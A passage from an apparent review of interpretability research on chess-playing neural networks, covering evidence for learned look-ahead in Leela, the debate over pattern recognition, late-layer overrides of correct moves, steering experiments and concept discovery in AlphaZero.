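The corrupted positions may be a third reason. Black can still take the knight in the same way with the extra pawn on h6, so the information about the capture may be almost identical on both boards, and swapping it would change nothing. A better test would use corrupted positions that change Black's best reply and as little else as possible.

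The network does seem to contain some information about the opponent's reply. Cruz trained probes that recover the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although probes on a random network also did fairly well for the first two moves. Jenner and colleagues noticed a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but did not study it further. Neither observation shows that the network uses the reply when it chooses the first move.

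The squares that pieces leave also matter less than expected. The original guess was that the network could store information about the rook's move from d4 to h4 on either square, but the effects appear mainly on target squares, and the researchers do not know why.

### Using a future move without searching

The experiments make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The probe tests directly for the 3rd move, but it cannot show that Leela uses the information. Patching and ablation show that Leela uses something stored on the 3rd move's target square, but identifying this as a future move takes some interpretation. Together they make a good case that, in many of these puzzles, the network contains information about the 3rd move that affects the 1st.

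The three lines of evidence are not fully independent, because they come from the same network and the same puzzles, and the researchers modelled the probe on L12H12. Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead" in a June 2024 preprint and "clear evidence" in the final version. The second description is better, since nobody has ruled out every other explanation for the effects.

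The experiments also don't show how Leela arrives at the 3rd move. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might first detect that a rook on h4 would give mate and then find a 1st move that prepares it. Or it might consider several 1st moves and look for a good continuation after each. Either process would make h4 important and let a probe find it.

L12H12 explains only a late step, because something in the network must already have singled out h4 from the other squares by layer 12. Tracing how it does this would be difficult, partly because a separate component of Leela adjusts the attention weights using information from the whole board.

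The experiments do not show that Leela compares alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues consider an important part of search. Under their definition, a network would still be looking ahead if it followed a single promising line and, if that line turned out badly, chose some safe move without looking further.

Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and described an informal test to Filan. The researchers set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a winning attack. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of the moves, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. This is how an evaluation should behave if either move is enough to win. But the researchers tried the test only briefly and did not publish the result, because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically.

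## Longer lines, alternative moves and the pattern-recognition objection

The knight sacrifice wins in three moves, but human players often have to calculate further, and they usually compare plans before choosing one. Cruz looked for both abilities in Leela, using the same network and methods as Jenner and colleagues. By then, a chess player who posts on LessWrong as p.b. had argued that this kind of evidence cannot show that the network calculates.

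### Labelling puzzles by target square

Cruz gives each puzzle a label with one digit per move. The first move's target square gets the digit 1. Each later move gets a new digit unless it lands on a square already used, in which case it repeats that square's digit. In the knight puzzle, the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares, as when a rook gives check on one square, the king steps aside to another and a queen mates on a third.

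Two equal digits in a row mean a capture, because the second piece can only land on that square by taking the first. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent takes the piece that the player has just moved, and in a 122 puzzle, the player takes the piece that the opponent has just moved. The labels leave out the squares that pieces come from, since patching those squares again had almost no effect.

For lines of three and five moves, Cruz used the filtered puzzles of Jenner and colleagues. Cruz also collected about 2,200 new puzzles with exactly seven moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn, so "seven moves ahead" means three turns by each side after the move the network has to choose.

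### The 5th and 7th moves

In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the 5th move's target square made Leela less likely to choose the correct 1st move. The size of the effect depended on the last three moves. In this table, different letters stand for different squares:

| Last three moves | Example | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | 11223 | The opponent takes the player's piece, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
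| ABC | 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | 11233 | The player takes the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The 3rd move follows the same order in three-move puzzles. The 7th move follows it only partly, and its effects are similar for AAC and ABC. Cruz proposed the order after looking at these puzzles, so it needs testing on new ones, but it makes sense for a player who looks ahead. In 11223, the player gives up a piece on the 1st move and another on the 3rd, and only the 5th move can justify both. When the last move just captures a piece that has only now arrived, foreseeing it matters less.

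L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's, also connects moves that are further apart. In 11223 puzzles it carries information from the 5th move's square to both the 1st's and the 3rd's. In a few types of seven-move puzzle it has a small effect from the 7th move's square to the 1st's. Cruz concludes that the head responds to the pattern of squares, not to how far ahead the moves are. This rule doesn't hold for some puzzle types, such as 12334 and 12344.

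Leela also seems to process mates differently from other wins. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, while L12H17, a head in the same layer, matters more when it does not. L12H17 mainly carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square in five-move puzzles, and hardly matters in three-move ones. A general calculating procedure would not need a separate head for mates, although it might use one to judge the final position.

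Probes predicted later moves less accurately than earlier ones. In 1123456 puzzles, where only the first two moves share a square, accuracy fell with each more distant move. For the 7th move it was low, only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Cruz takes this to mean that the 7th move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Part of the decline may come from how Cruz selected the seven-move puzzles. There were too few to apply the original filter, so Cruz allowed the weak network to give the 1st move a probability of up to 20% and no longer required the opponent's first reply to be obvious. Leela had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but Cruz lists no such requirement for the 5th and 7th. Some of these puzzles may contain a 7th move that Leela would not choose even after reaching that position, and a probe could not be expected to find such a move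 three turns earlier.

In 12345 puzzles, the probe was less accurate on the opponent's 4th move than on the player's 5th. This looks odd if the network plays through the line one move at a time, because it would need the 4th move first. However, only the player's moves in a Lichess puzzle have to be unique, so the opponent may have several equally good 4th moves that all allow the same 5th. Repeating the test on puzzles with only one possible 4th move would show whether this explains the result.

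### Two lines at once

Following one good line is not yet comparing alternatives. To test for that, Cruz needed positions in which Leela hesitates between two moves, and the requirements were strict:

- Leela had to give each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%.
- After either move, it had to give at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one continuation.
- The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares.
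- One line had to be the puzzle's solution, and that solution could not be a mate.
- The corrupted position had to spoil both lines.

Filtering left 609 of the 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles. Cruz then patched one square at a time. Patching the target square of move B made Leela more likely to choose move A, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because Leela computes move B's score partly from that square. More interestingly, patching the target square of line B's 3rd move, which disrupts that line's continuation, often also made Leela more likely to choose move A.

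The shift is good evidence that Leela holds information about both continuations, but it does not require any comparison between them. Leela turns its raw scores for moves into probabilities with the same formula as the probe for the 3rd move. If A and B are the only serious candidates, with raw scores s_A and s_B, the log odds of A are approximately

s_A − s_B.

Anything that lowers B's score by 1 therefore raises A's log odds by about 1, even if the network computed the two scores independently. Measuring the raw scores would show whether the lines compete only at the output, which would be the case if spoiling line B left s_A unchanged.

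When both lines have the 112 pattern, the head L12H12 carries information from each line's 3rd square to that line's own 1st square, with little exchange between the lines. The exceptions were a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, in which two different first moves each lead to mate on the player's second turn. In those positions, the head also linked the 3rd square of one line to the 1st square of the other. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions.

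Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar conclusion about another Leela network, BT4, by a different method. They replaced each layer with an approximation made of many simple features, only a few of which are active on any square. One feature marks squares that the player's bishop can reach. They then mapped the computation behind a given move by switching off features one at a time to see which ones affected the move's probability, and which other features they affected along the way. The computations for different candidate moves in the same position ran largely in parallel. They think this fits the design of the output, which scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends.

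If Leela handles alternatives this way, it differs from a human player, who goes back and looks harder at one plan after finding a flaw in another. A network that computes all its candidates side by side in a fixed number of layers cannot do this unless information passes between the candidates before the end. Jenner's informal test used positions with two winning attacks, and the predicted result fell most when the researchers disrupted both. This is closer to testing whether Leela compares alternatives, because it measures Leela's evaluation of the whole position. No larger version of the test appears to exist.

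### Patterns several moves long

p.b., the player who would make the knight sacrifice instantly because its pattern is familiar, raised the objection in the comments on the LessWrong post by Jenner and colleagues. A network could learn the same pattern and then, gradually, its exceptions, such as a black bishop that can block the mate. p.b. calls this multi-move pattern recognition.

Such a pattern would produce the same experimental results as look-ahead. To apply it, the network has to check whether the rook can safely reach h4, so patching h4 should make the knight move less likely. The rook's destination is part of the pattern, so a probe should find it. Some attention head has to carry the result of the check from h4 to g6, where the network scores the knight move. In p.b.'s view, any network that solves these puzzles must contain this information, and the real question is "how it got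 there".

The two accounts differ on how the network would handle a case it has never met. Suppose that no piece ever blocked this particular mate in Leela's training games. The network might still have a general ability to work out where a bishop can go. p.b. argues that a pattern recogniser would play the knight sacrifice anyway, because it never learned to connect the bishop with this attack. A network that looks ahead would reach the position after the rook move, find that the bishop can block, and reject the sacrifice.

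Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between these extremes. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might apply the lesson only to that square. Or it might apply it more broadly, to the whole h-file, to rook mates on any file, to mates by other pieces, or even to attacks that trap a queen instead of a king. At some point along this range, the pattern becomes something most people would call an algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. He cited the attention heads as evidence against very narrow patterns, because they seem to do the same job in many positions.

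Cruz's later results fit a view between planning and pattern matching. L12H12 plays a similar role at different stages of a line and in thousands of positions with different pieces on different squares, which is much more general than a memorised attack on h8. But it depends on which moves share a square and has a special connection with mates. Cruz lists the inability to tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching as a limitation of the study.

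p.b. did not think the answer depended on drawing a sharp boundary, and proposed a thought experiment. Train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. Then take one tactical motif and remove its positions from the lessons about mate, but leave them in the lessons about moves. The network will still learn to play the right moves. If it looks ahead, it can follow those moves to the final position and see that it is mate. If it relies on patterns, it should fail, because it has never learned that this pattern leads to mate.

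Jenner expected the network to predict mate correctly for a narrow motif but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. The result would also depend on the network's design, because Leela's policy and value networks share 15 layers. If those layers compute something like "this attack works" to choose moves, the part that predicts mate could use it without working through any moves. Success would then be weaker evidence for look-ahead than p.b. suggests, though failure would still be evidence against look-ahead.

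### A test with composed problems

A few months later, p.b. ran a related test on Leela without retraining it. A person who finds a mating combination becomes confident of winning at the same moment. Leela's value network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, so p.b. could check whether the predicted probability of a win was high when the policy network chose the right first move. If that move was a guess based on familiar features, the probability may be low despite the coming mate.

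p.b. took the positions from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent these problems to be beautiful and hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those of ordinary games. This makes them a good place to look for calculation that works outside familiar territory. Most of them were unsuitable:

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Collected from the website | 193,704 |
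| Normal rules, with a solution that Stockfish confirmed | 54,424 |
| Only one winning move | 1,895 |
| Of these, mates in fewer than ten turns | 1,274 |

The third step kept only problems with a single winning move, so a wrong choice throws away the win. This step removed more otherwise usable problems than any other, because in a typical composition White is winning easily and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela never had to learn.

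p.b. counted a problem as solved if Leela chose the right first move, whether or not the network would have found the later moves. By this measure, Leela solved slightly over half of the 1,895 problems, and it solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Human solvers and search engines do better on shorter mates, because each extra turn adds work and opportunities for error. p.b. suggested that composers of short problems have to put all the surprise into the first move, while in a longer problem it can come later. If so, the result reflects how easy the first moves are to guess more than how far Leela can look ahead.

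The value network's predictions are harder to explain away. For mates that Leela solved, the average probability of winning was about 40%, whatever the length of the mate. For mates it missed, the average was about 30%. Suppose that in a share f of the solved problems Leela saw the mate and gave a probability near 100%, and that in the others it was as unsure as in the problems it missed. Then

f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0.4,

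which gives f = 1/7, or about 14%. Even if the probability in the other solved problems had been zero, f could not exceed 40%. In most of these positions, Leela evidently chose the right move without recognising that it wins by force.

p.b. also sorted the solved problems by material. When White was far enough behind, the average probability of winning dropped to zero, although White has a winning move in every one of these positions and Leela had chosen it. A person who sees a forced mate stops caring about the missing pieces. The drop suggests that Leela's evaluation of these problems rests largely on material and other general features.

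p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles or at predicting results. The results did not exclude a mixture, in which patterns do most of the work and some form of look-ahead occasionally helps.

### Jenner's reply

Jenner thought the problems were so hard that Leela often did not know what was going on in them. A first move can look natural for ordinary reasons, and a network that plays it for those reasons is right partly by luck. The puzzles in the original study came through a filter against exactly this, since a much weaker network had to consider the right move unlikely. He made several predictions about the composed problems:

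- The weak network would often give the correct first move a fair probability.
- Leela would be less confident in its choices than in the filtered puzzles.
- It would often go wrong later in a line that it had started correctly.
- Patching and ablation would have smaller effects.

These predictions are easy to check, and testing the third would be especially useful. If Leela plays the first move correctly and then misses the mate when it is one turn away, it cannot have chosen the first move by looking ahead to the mate. Nobody seems to have published results for any of these predictions.

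p.b. had considered filtering with a weak network but expected a different complaint: that choosing problems on which weak transformers fail makes it unsurprising when a stronger one fails too. Both worries could be met by repeating the value test on the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, with positions of similar material in which Leela misses the solution as a comparison. There is already some reason to expect a different result there, because disabling L12H12 in the filtered puzzles also made Leela less confident of winning.

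Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than the titles "for" and "against" suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. His claim was about a narrow set of tactical puzzles. p.b. accepted that the original study had been careful to use the term "look-ahead", and mainly criticized stronger words such as "search", "reasoning" and "algorithm". Jenner still objected to using one unusual kind of problem to rule out a substantial role for calculation.

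They also pictured the range between memory and calculation differently. p.b. expected a turning point in training: once a network has an algorithm that works for any position, it can discard much of its stored knowledge, as some small networks do on toy tasks. p.b. doubted that this happens in Leela. Jenner pictured a range from a table that lists every position to a brute-force search with no knowledge of chess. He saw no particular turning point on this range and placed Leela far from both ends.

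### Tests that could separate the two

If Leela calculates, it should handle new combinations of familiar pieces and rules, and its success should depend more on how long and forcing a line is than on how common the pattern is in its training games. If it stores patterns instead, it should do well on common lines even when they are long and fail on rare ones even when they are short.

p.b. proposed training Leela on help-mates. In these problems Black cooperates with White to get checkmated, so nearly everything the network knows about an opponent's sensible replies becomes useless, while the pieces move as before and mate is still mate. A network with a general procedure for following moves should adapt quickly. Jenner expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than an untrained network would, but mainly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition, and p.b. agreed that the result would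 be hard to interpret. Learning speed alone would therefore not decide the question. It would help to check whether heads such as L12H12 start linking the squares of the new solutions, or whether the retrained network uses other parts instead. Neither this experiment nor the one with the missing motif appears to have been published for Leela.

Mészáros and colleagues ran the closest test so far, using their Stockfish-trained transformer. They removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions with a combination of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They tested the network on 1,000 puzzles with such combinations and 1,000 ordinary ones. It played the whole solution correctly in 54.7% of the unusual puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. With samples of this size, a gap that large would arise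 by chance about 6% of the time.

The network did not depend on having seen the exact set of pieces before. But an extra queen in the corner leaves most tactical patterns intact, and a back-rank mate works the same way with or without it, so both accounts predict good results here. A test that distinguishes them would need positions where the unusual piece changes the outcome, for example by refuting a familiar sacrifice in a way that never occurs in the training data.

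Mészáros and colleagues also built much stranger boards, with two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights against Black's king. The network's moves were still legal 90.2% of the time, but it chose Stockfish's top move in only 2.0% of positions and one of the top ten in 13.8%. Since the goal and the moves of the pieces are unchanged, these results suggest a failure to calculate, but the measure is harsh. With so many pieces, White can usually win in dozens of ways, and a move that mates a few turns later than necessary may rank below the top ten. Counting how often the chosen move still forces mate would be fairer.

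In the Horde variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Against weakened engines, the same network won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. It did better as Black, the side with the new goal, probably because its existing tendency to capture pieces serves that goal. Since existing tendencies can lead to success in an unfamiliar game, a test of calculation needs positions where they lead to the wrong move.

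Leela's failures on very short mates are some of the clearest evidence that it does not reliably look ahead, because these mates require so little calculation. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White's queen can capture on h7 with immediate mate. BT4 gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. The map of its computation included the bishop on d3, which makes the mate possible by protecting the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues traced the network's preference to features connected with White's pawn on g2, which made it give too much weight to defence. Looking one move ahead would have shown that the queen capture ends the game and that the g2 pawn no longer matters.

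## Correct solutions that the network finds and then drops

A chess player sometimes finds a winning sacrifice, distrusts it and plays a safe move instead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported something similar in Leela. For some puzzles, the right move leads in the middle layers but not in the final output. Their 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, concludes that Leela's look-ahead finds the solution to these puzzles and that a learned preference for safe play then overrides it.

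### Reading a move from every layer

The layer-by-layer probabilities for the knight puzzle came from the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly into the network's output stage. (Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities.) The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* applies it to Maia-3. It can work because each layer adds a correction to the activations instead of replacing them, so their format stays roughly the same across layers.

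Leela required an adaptation. In most current language models, nothing changes the running sum of corrections between one layer and the next. Leela also rescales the sum after every addition, an operation called layer normalisation. Each layer contains two steps of the form

h_new = Norm(α·h + f(h)),

where h stands for the activations, f(h) for the correction and α for a constant of about 2.34. Sandmann and colleagues set f(h) to zero in every layer after the one they want to read, but keep the normalisation. The activations then go through the usual rescaling without any further computation. The normalisation steps also add learned constants, which the researchers leave out. Keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

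A variant called the tuned lens trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. It would be a poor choice here because it learns to remove the disagreements between layers that the study examines.

The researchers made a player out of each layer's reading, which always chose the most probable move, and had these players compete in a tournament:

| Move read after | Rating |
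|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises with every layer, which suggests that the readings are meaningful. The last three layers add 1,151 points, more than all the earlier layers combined, and they also reorder the moves. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking. The network's play therefore improves from layer to layer on average, but its choice in a single position can change several times.

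### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move is the top choice in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In their main example, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check, which forces mate on Black's next turn, and every other move loses.

| After layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
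| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Leela retreats the queen to c8, which Stockfish scores as almost five pawns worse for Black.

To collect such cases, the researchers used the version of the look-ahead filter that Cruz describes, which keeps puzzles where a much weaker network gives the first move a low probability and the opponent's reply a high one. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the game reached them, to make sure Leela could finish the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they tested, including smaller ones.

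The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. In 3,781 puzzles (43.7%), the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, and the last layer changed that. In the others, it had already lost first place by then.

In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's value network gives the higher winning probability to the position after the correct move. This comparison requires playing the moves on the board and running the network again, which amounts to a search one move deep, so it does not show that Leela identifies the win when choosing its move. At the puzzles' starting positions, the value network gives an average winning probability of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for puzzles that Leela solves. In the f1 example, it gives 1.4% at the start and 99.8% after the queen captures.

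Sandmann and colleagues point out that the value network's low estimates for the forgotten puzzles are consistent with the policy. The value network learns to predict the results of games in which the policy guides the play, so its estimate should be low when the policy is unlikely to find the win. To check this, they averaged the winning probabilities after every legal move, weighting each move by the probability the policy gave it. The average for the forgotten puzzles was 23.0%, close to the value network's direct estimate of 21.6%.

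The same figures help with p.b.'s test of whether Leela knows that it is winning when it chooses the right move. The gap between solved and missed puzzles is much wider here than in the composed problems, where it was about ten percentage points. Repeating the earlier calculation,

f + 0.216(1 − f) = 0.63,

gives f ≈ 0.53. Leela would then recognise the win in about half of the solved puzzles, compared with one in seven of the composed problems. This is only a rough estimate because the solved and forgotten puzzles may differ in material and in other ways.

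### Whether look-ahead found the solution

An intermediate layer can rank the right move first for a poor reason. In the f1 example, the queen capture already leads after layer 0, where the network plays at a rating of about 600 and can have done almost no calculation. Early layers often favour captures, and the first move of the solution is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Some of the forgotten solutions may therefore have been lucky guesses that later layers dropped.

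Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated their tests on forgotten puzzles, in which Leela finds the correct move and then drops it. Leela still gives that move some probability, so an intervention can lower the move's log odds further.

In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds more than 95% of patches on random squares did. The researchers also cut the single attention weight through which L12H12 carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's. As in solved puzzles, this lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In the f1 example, it reduced the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

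Probes found the target square of the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is probably because the lines in those puzzles are harder to guess.

These results show that look-ahead still supports the correct move in the final output, though it is outweighed there, but not that look-ahead originally put the move on top. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which the patching effect was present and the correct move led after layer 13. They cut the L12H12 weight and checked which move led after that layer. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead. Cutting the L12H12 weight together with the matching weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure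 to 44.4%.

Information about the 3rd move can also reach the 1st move's square by other routes, so these percentages are minimums. They are good evidence that look-ahead produced many of the intermediate solutions. In the remaining puzzles, the information may have taken another route, or the network may have favored the capture without looking ahead.

### The late shift towards safe play

To find out what outweighs the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used human concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. They measured how much the moves a layer favours would increase king safety, for example, rather than training probes to test whether the layer represents it.

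For a move m that leads from position s to position s′, the change in a concept c is

Δc_m = c(s′) − c(s).

The preference of layer ℓ for the concept is the average change, weighted by the layer's probability π_ℓ(m) for each legal move:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m.

Suppose a layer gives 60% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 40% to a move that lowers it by 10. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 hundredths of a pawn.

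The researchers calculated this for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. They treated four terms as related to safety: the safety of the player's king, the opponent's threats, the player's threats and the weakness of the opponent's king. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the network favours these moves less and increasingly favours moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

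Better moves alone might be expected to improve all four terms, so the decline in the two attacking terms suggests that style changes too. But strong moves in engine games may be quieter than weak ones, since a beginner's attack often fails. The measure also covers only the board immediately after the move, so it includes what a sacrifice gives up but not what it wins two moves later. The shift shows that the last layers favour safer moves on average in ordinary positions, but not whether this preference removes the solutions to puzzles.

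### Steering against safety

The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the network runs. For each concept and layer, they calculated which change in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for the concept, and averaged it over 10,000 ordinary positions. They then added this direction v to the activations on all 64 squares:

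h′ = h + α · L · v,

where L is the average length of the activation lists at that layer, v has length 1 and α, here a different constant, sets the strength. A negative α reduces the preference.

The best setting placed less weight on limiting the opponent's threats. After layer 13, it added a vector half as long as a typical activation vector (α = −0.5), which is a considerable change. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had previously solved.

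Choosing the best of many settings can exaggerate its effect, so the researchers repeatedly chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other, which gave the figure of 92.4%. They also applied the setting to the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, after removing 53 that were in the general set. None of the remaining puzzles had been used to choose the setting, and it recovered 71.7% of them.

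As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way. Steering with three of the four safety terms worked much better than steering with the random directions at every layer. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers.

The random directions show that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size does not have this effect, but they are a weak control because they may hardly affect the choice of move, while the concept directions were calculated from what changes it. Other chess concepts are a fairer comparison because the researchers derived their directions in the same way. Several of these also beat the random directions, although by less than the three best safety terms, so some of the benefit is not specific to safety.

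### What the training search would have chosen

The policy learns to match the move choices of Leela's tree search, not to solve puzzles. If the search would have rejected these sacrifices, then dropping them in the last layers was consistent with the training objective.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings of the original training run. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of them, the policy read after layer 13 was closer to this distribution of visits, the policy's training target, than the final output was. Training on these positions would have pushed the network toward the solution, but they most likely never came up. The last layers are therefore probably applying a learned adjustment that works in the positions Leela trained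 on.

The habit is useful overall. The researchers also ran the complete engine with its policy read after layer 13 instead of after the last layer, and counted how often it played the correct first move:

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, full policy | Forgotten puzzles, policy after layer 13 | Solved puzzles, policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
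| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the policy's first choice. Leaving out the last layer then solves 3,781 forgotten puzzles but fails about 5,500 (23.3%) of the 23,601 that the full network solves. The last layer therefore helps more than it hurts, even on tactical puzzles, where caution should be least helpful. With enough search, the engine finds nearly all the solutions with or without the last layer.

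### Recovered solutions or added aggression

Steering could help simply because nearly all these solutions are captures, checks or sacrifices. A network pushed towards aggression should solve more puzzles whether or not it had found the solutions earlier.

Some of the results fit this explanation. With steering, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519 newly solved puzzles, these percentages imply that the set contained roughly 450 forgotten and 700 never-solved puzzles. About 240 of the gains, nearly half, therefore came from puzzles for which no layer had a complete solution. Some layers may still have found the first move and missed a later one, because a layer had to play the whole line correctly to count as solving a puzzle in this set.

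The override hypothesis predicts the higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles, but a general push towards aggression could also produce it. If the correct move tends to rank closer to the top in forgotten puzzles, a smaller push would make it the network's first choice. A test could separate the two explanations by comparing forgotten and never-solved puzzles in which the final output gives the correct move the same probability.

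However, aggression alone cannot determine which move the network should play, because the added vector is the same in every position and carries no information about the particular puzzle. Where a position offers several checks and captures, the network must already have rated the right one above the others. To measure how much this matters, one could, as a simple baseline, choose the most probable check or capture in Leela's normal output and count the share of forgotten puzzles this solves. If that share were close to 71.7%, steering would add little to the case for safety in particular.

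Sandmann and colleagues accept that puzzles reward aggression. They think this is why a preference that suits ordinary games fails here, and they take the 129 lost puzzles as evidence that less caution does not always help. They also tested whether the safety terms merely stand in for types of move, by measuring how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Concepts that did this better tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. The three best safety terms recovered more than this trend predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the other concepts' typical deviation from it.

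This makes it less likely that "opponent's threats" is just another name for "prefer captures". It does not resolve the objection about puzzles, because a general preference for risk would help solve them even if it were unrelated to any particular type of move.

Another experiment tests where the steering takes effect. Steering the network at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king solved 92.1% of the general set, almost as many as the best late setting. In the forgotten puzzles that early steering recovered, the correct move's probability changed almost as usual through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the last layer. Early steering therefore seems to weaken the final reversal rather than help the network calculate. This is some of the better evidence for an override, although the last layer might respond to an aggressive signal in the same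 way when there is no winning attack.

The study measures the effects of steering only on puzzles. A more revealing test would use the false sacrifices described earlier, in which an unusual detail refutes a familiar attack. The network should still reject these sacrifices if steering brings out its calculation, but should start to play them if steering only makes it more aggressive. Games between the steered and the normal network would show how much the extra risk hurts its results in ordinary positions.

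Sandmann and colleagues list other limits. They ran the causal experiments on one network, whose unusual placement of layer normalisation might contribute to the late reversals. Stockfish's terms are only proxies for whatever Leela represents as safety. The study also does not describe how the network implements the preference, for example which components of the last layer lower the score of a sacrifice.

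Lin and colleagues traced a comparable preference in BT4 to a feature that marks the player's own pawn on g2, though only in the position where the network ranked a mate in one as its second choice. Switching off the feature raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 90.6%. Removing the pawn itself had almost the same effect, raising it to 91.7%.

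## Extracting concepts that grandmasters lacked

A probe for king safety can show whether AlphaZero represents king safety, but it cannot find a concept that nobody has named. McGrath and colleagues could therefore use probes to find only the concepts on their list. They also used matrix factorisation, which does not need a list, but a person still had to recognise each pattern it produced, and people tend to recognise what they already know.

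In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and grandmasters lack. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier probing study. A revised version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in *PNAS* in March 2025.

The researchers write H for all human players' knowledge and M for all the machine's knowledge. The overlap, M∩H, contains ideas such as the relative values of the pieces, which AlphaZero learned without being taught. H−M is the knowledge that only people have, which might include how to exploit an opponent's tiredness. The researchers wanted to search M−H, the knowledge that only the machine has, which can include new ways of combining familiar ideas as well as entirely new ideas.

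Humans may be unable to learn part of M−H, the machine knowledge that humans lack. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a machine concept "alien" if there is effectively no way to translate it into human terms. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a learner can pick up from examples, so they would probably miss many alien ones. Even a learnable concept may have no name, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need to invent new words for machine concepts. The chess study avoids the need for names by presenting each concept as a set of positions with AlphaZero's moves.

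### Do AlphaZero's games contain anything extra?

Schut and colleagues first looked for evidence that M−H is not empty. They ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and stacked each layer's activations into a table with one row per position. They did this for positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmaster games, then compared the ranks of the two tables. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the rows vary. For example, if every row is a weighted sum of the same three patterns, the rank is at most 3.

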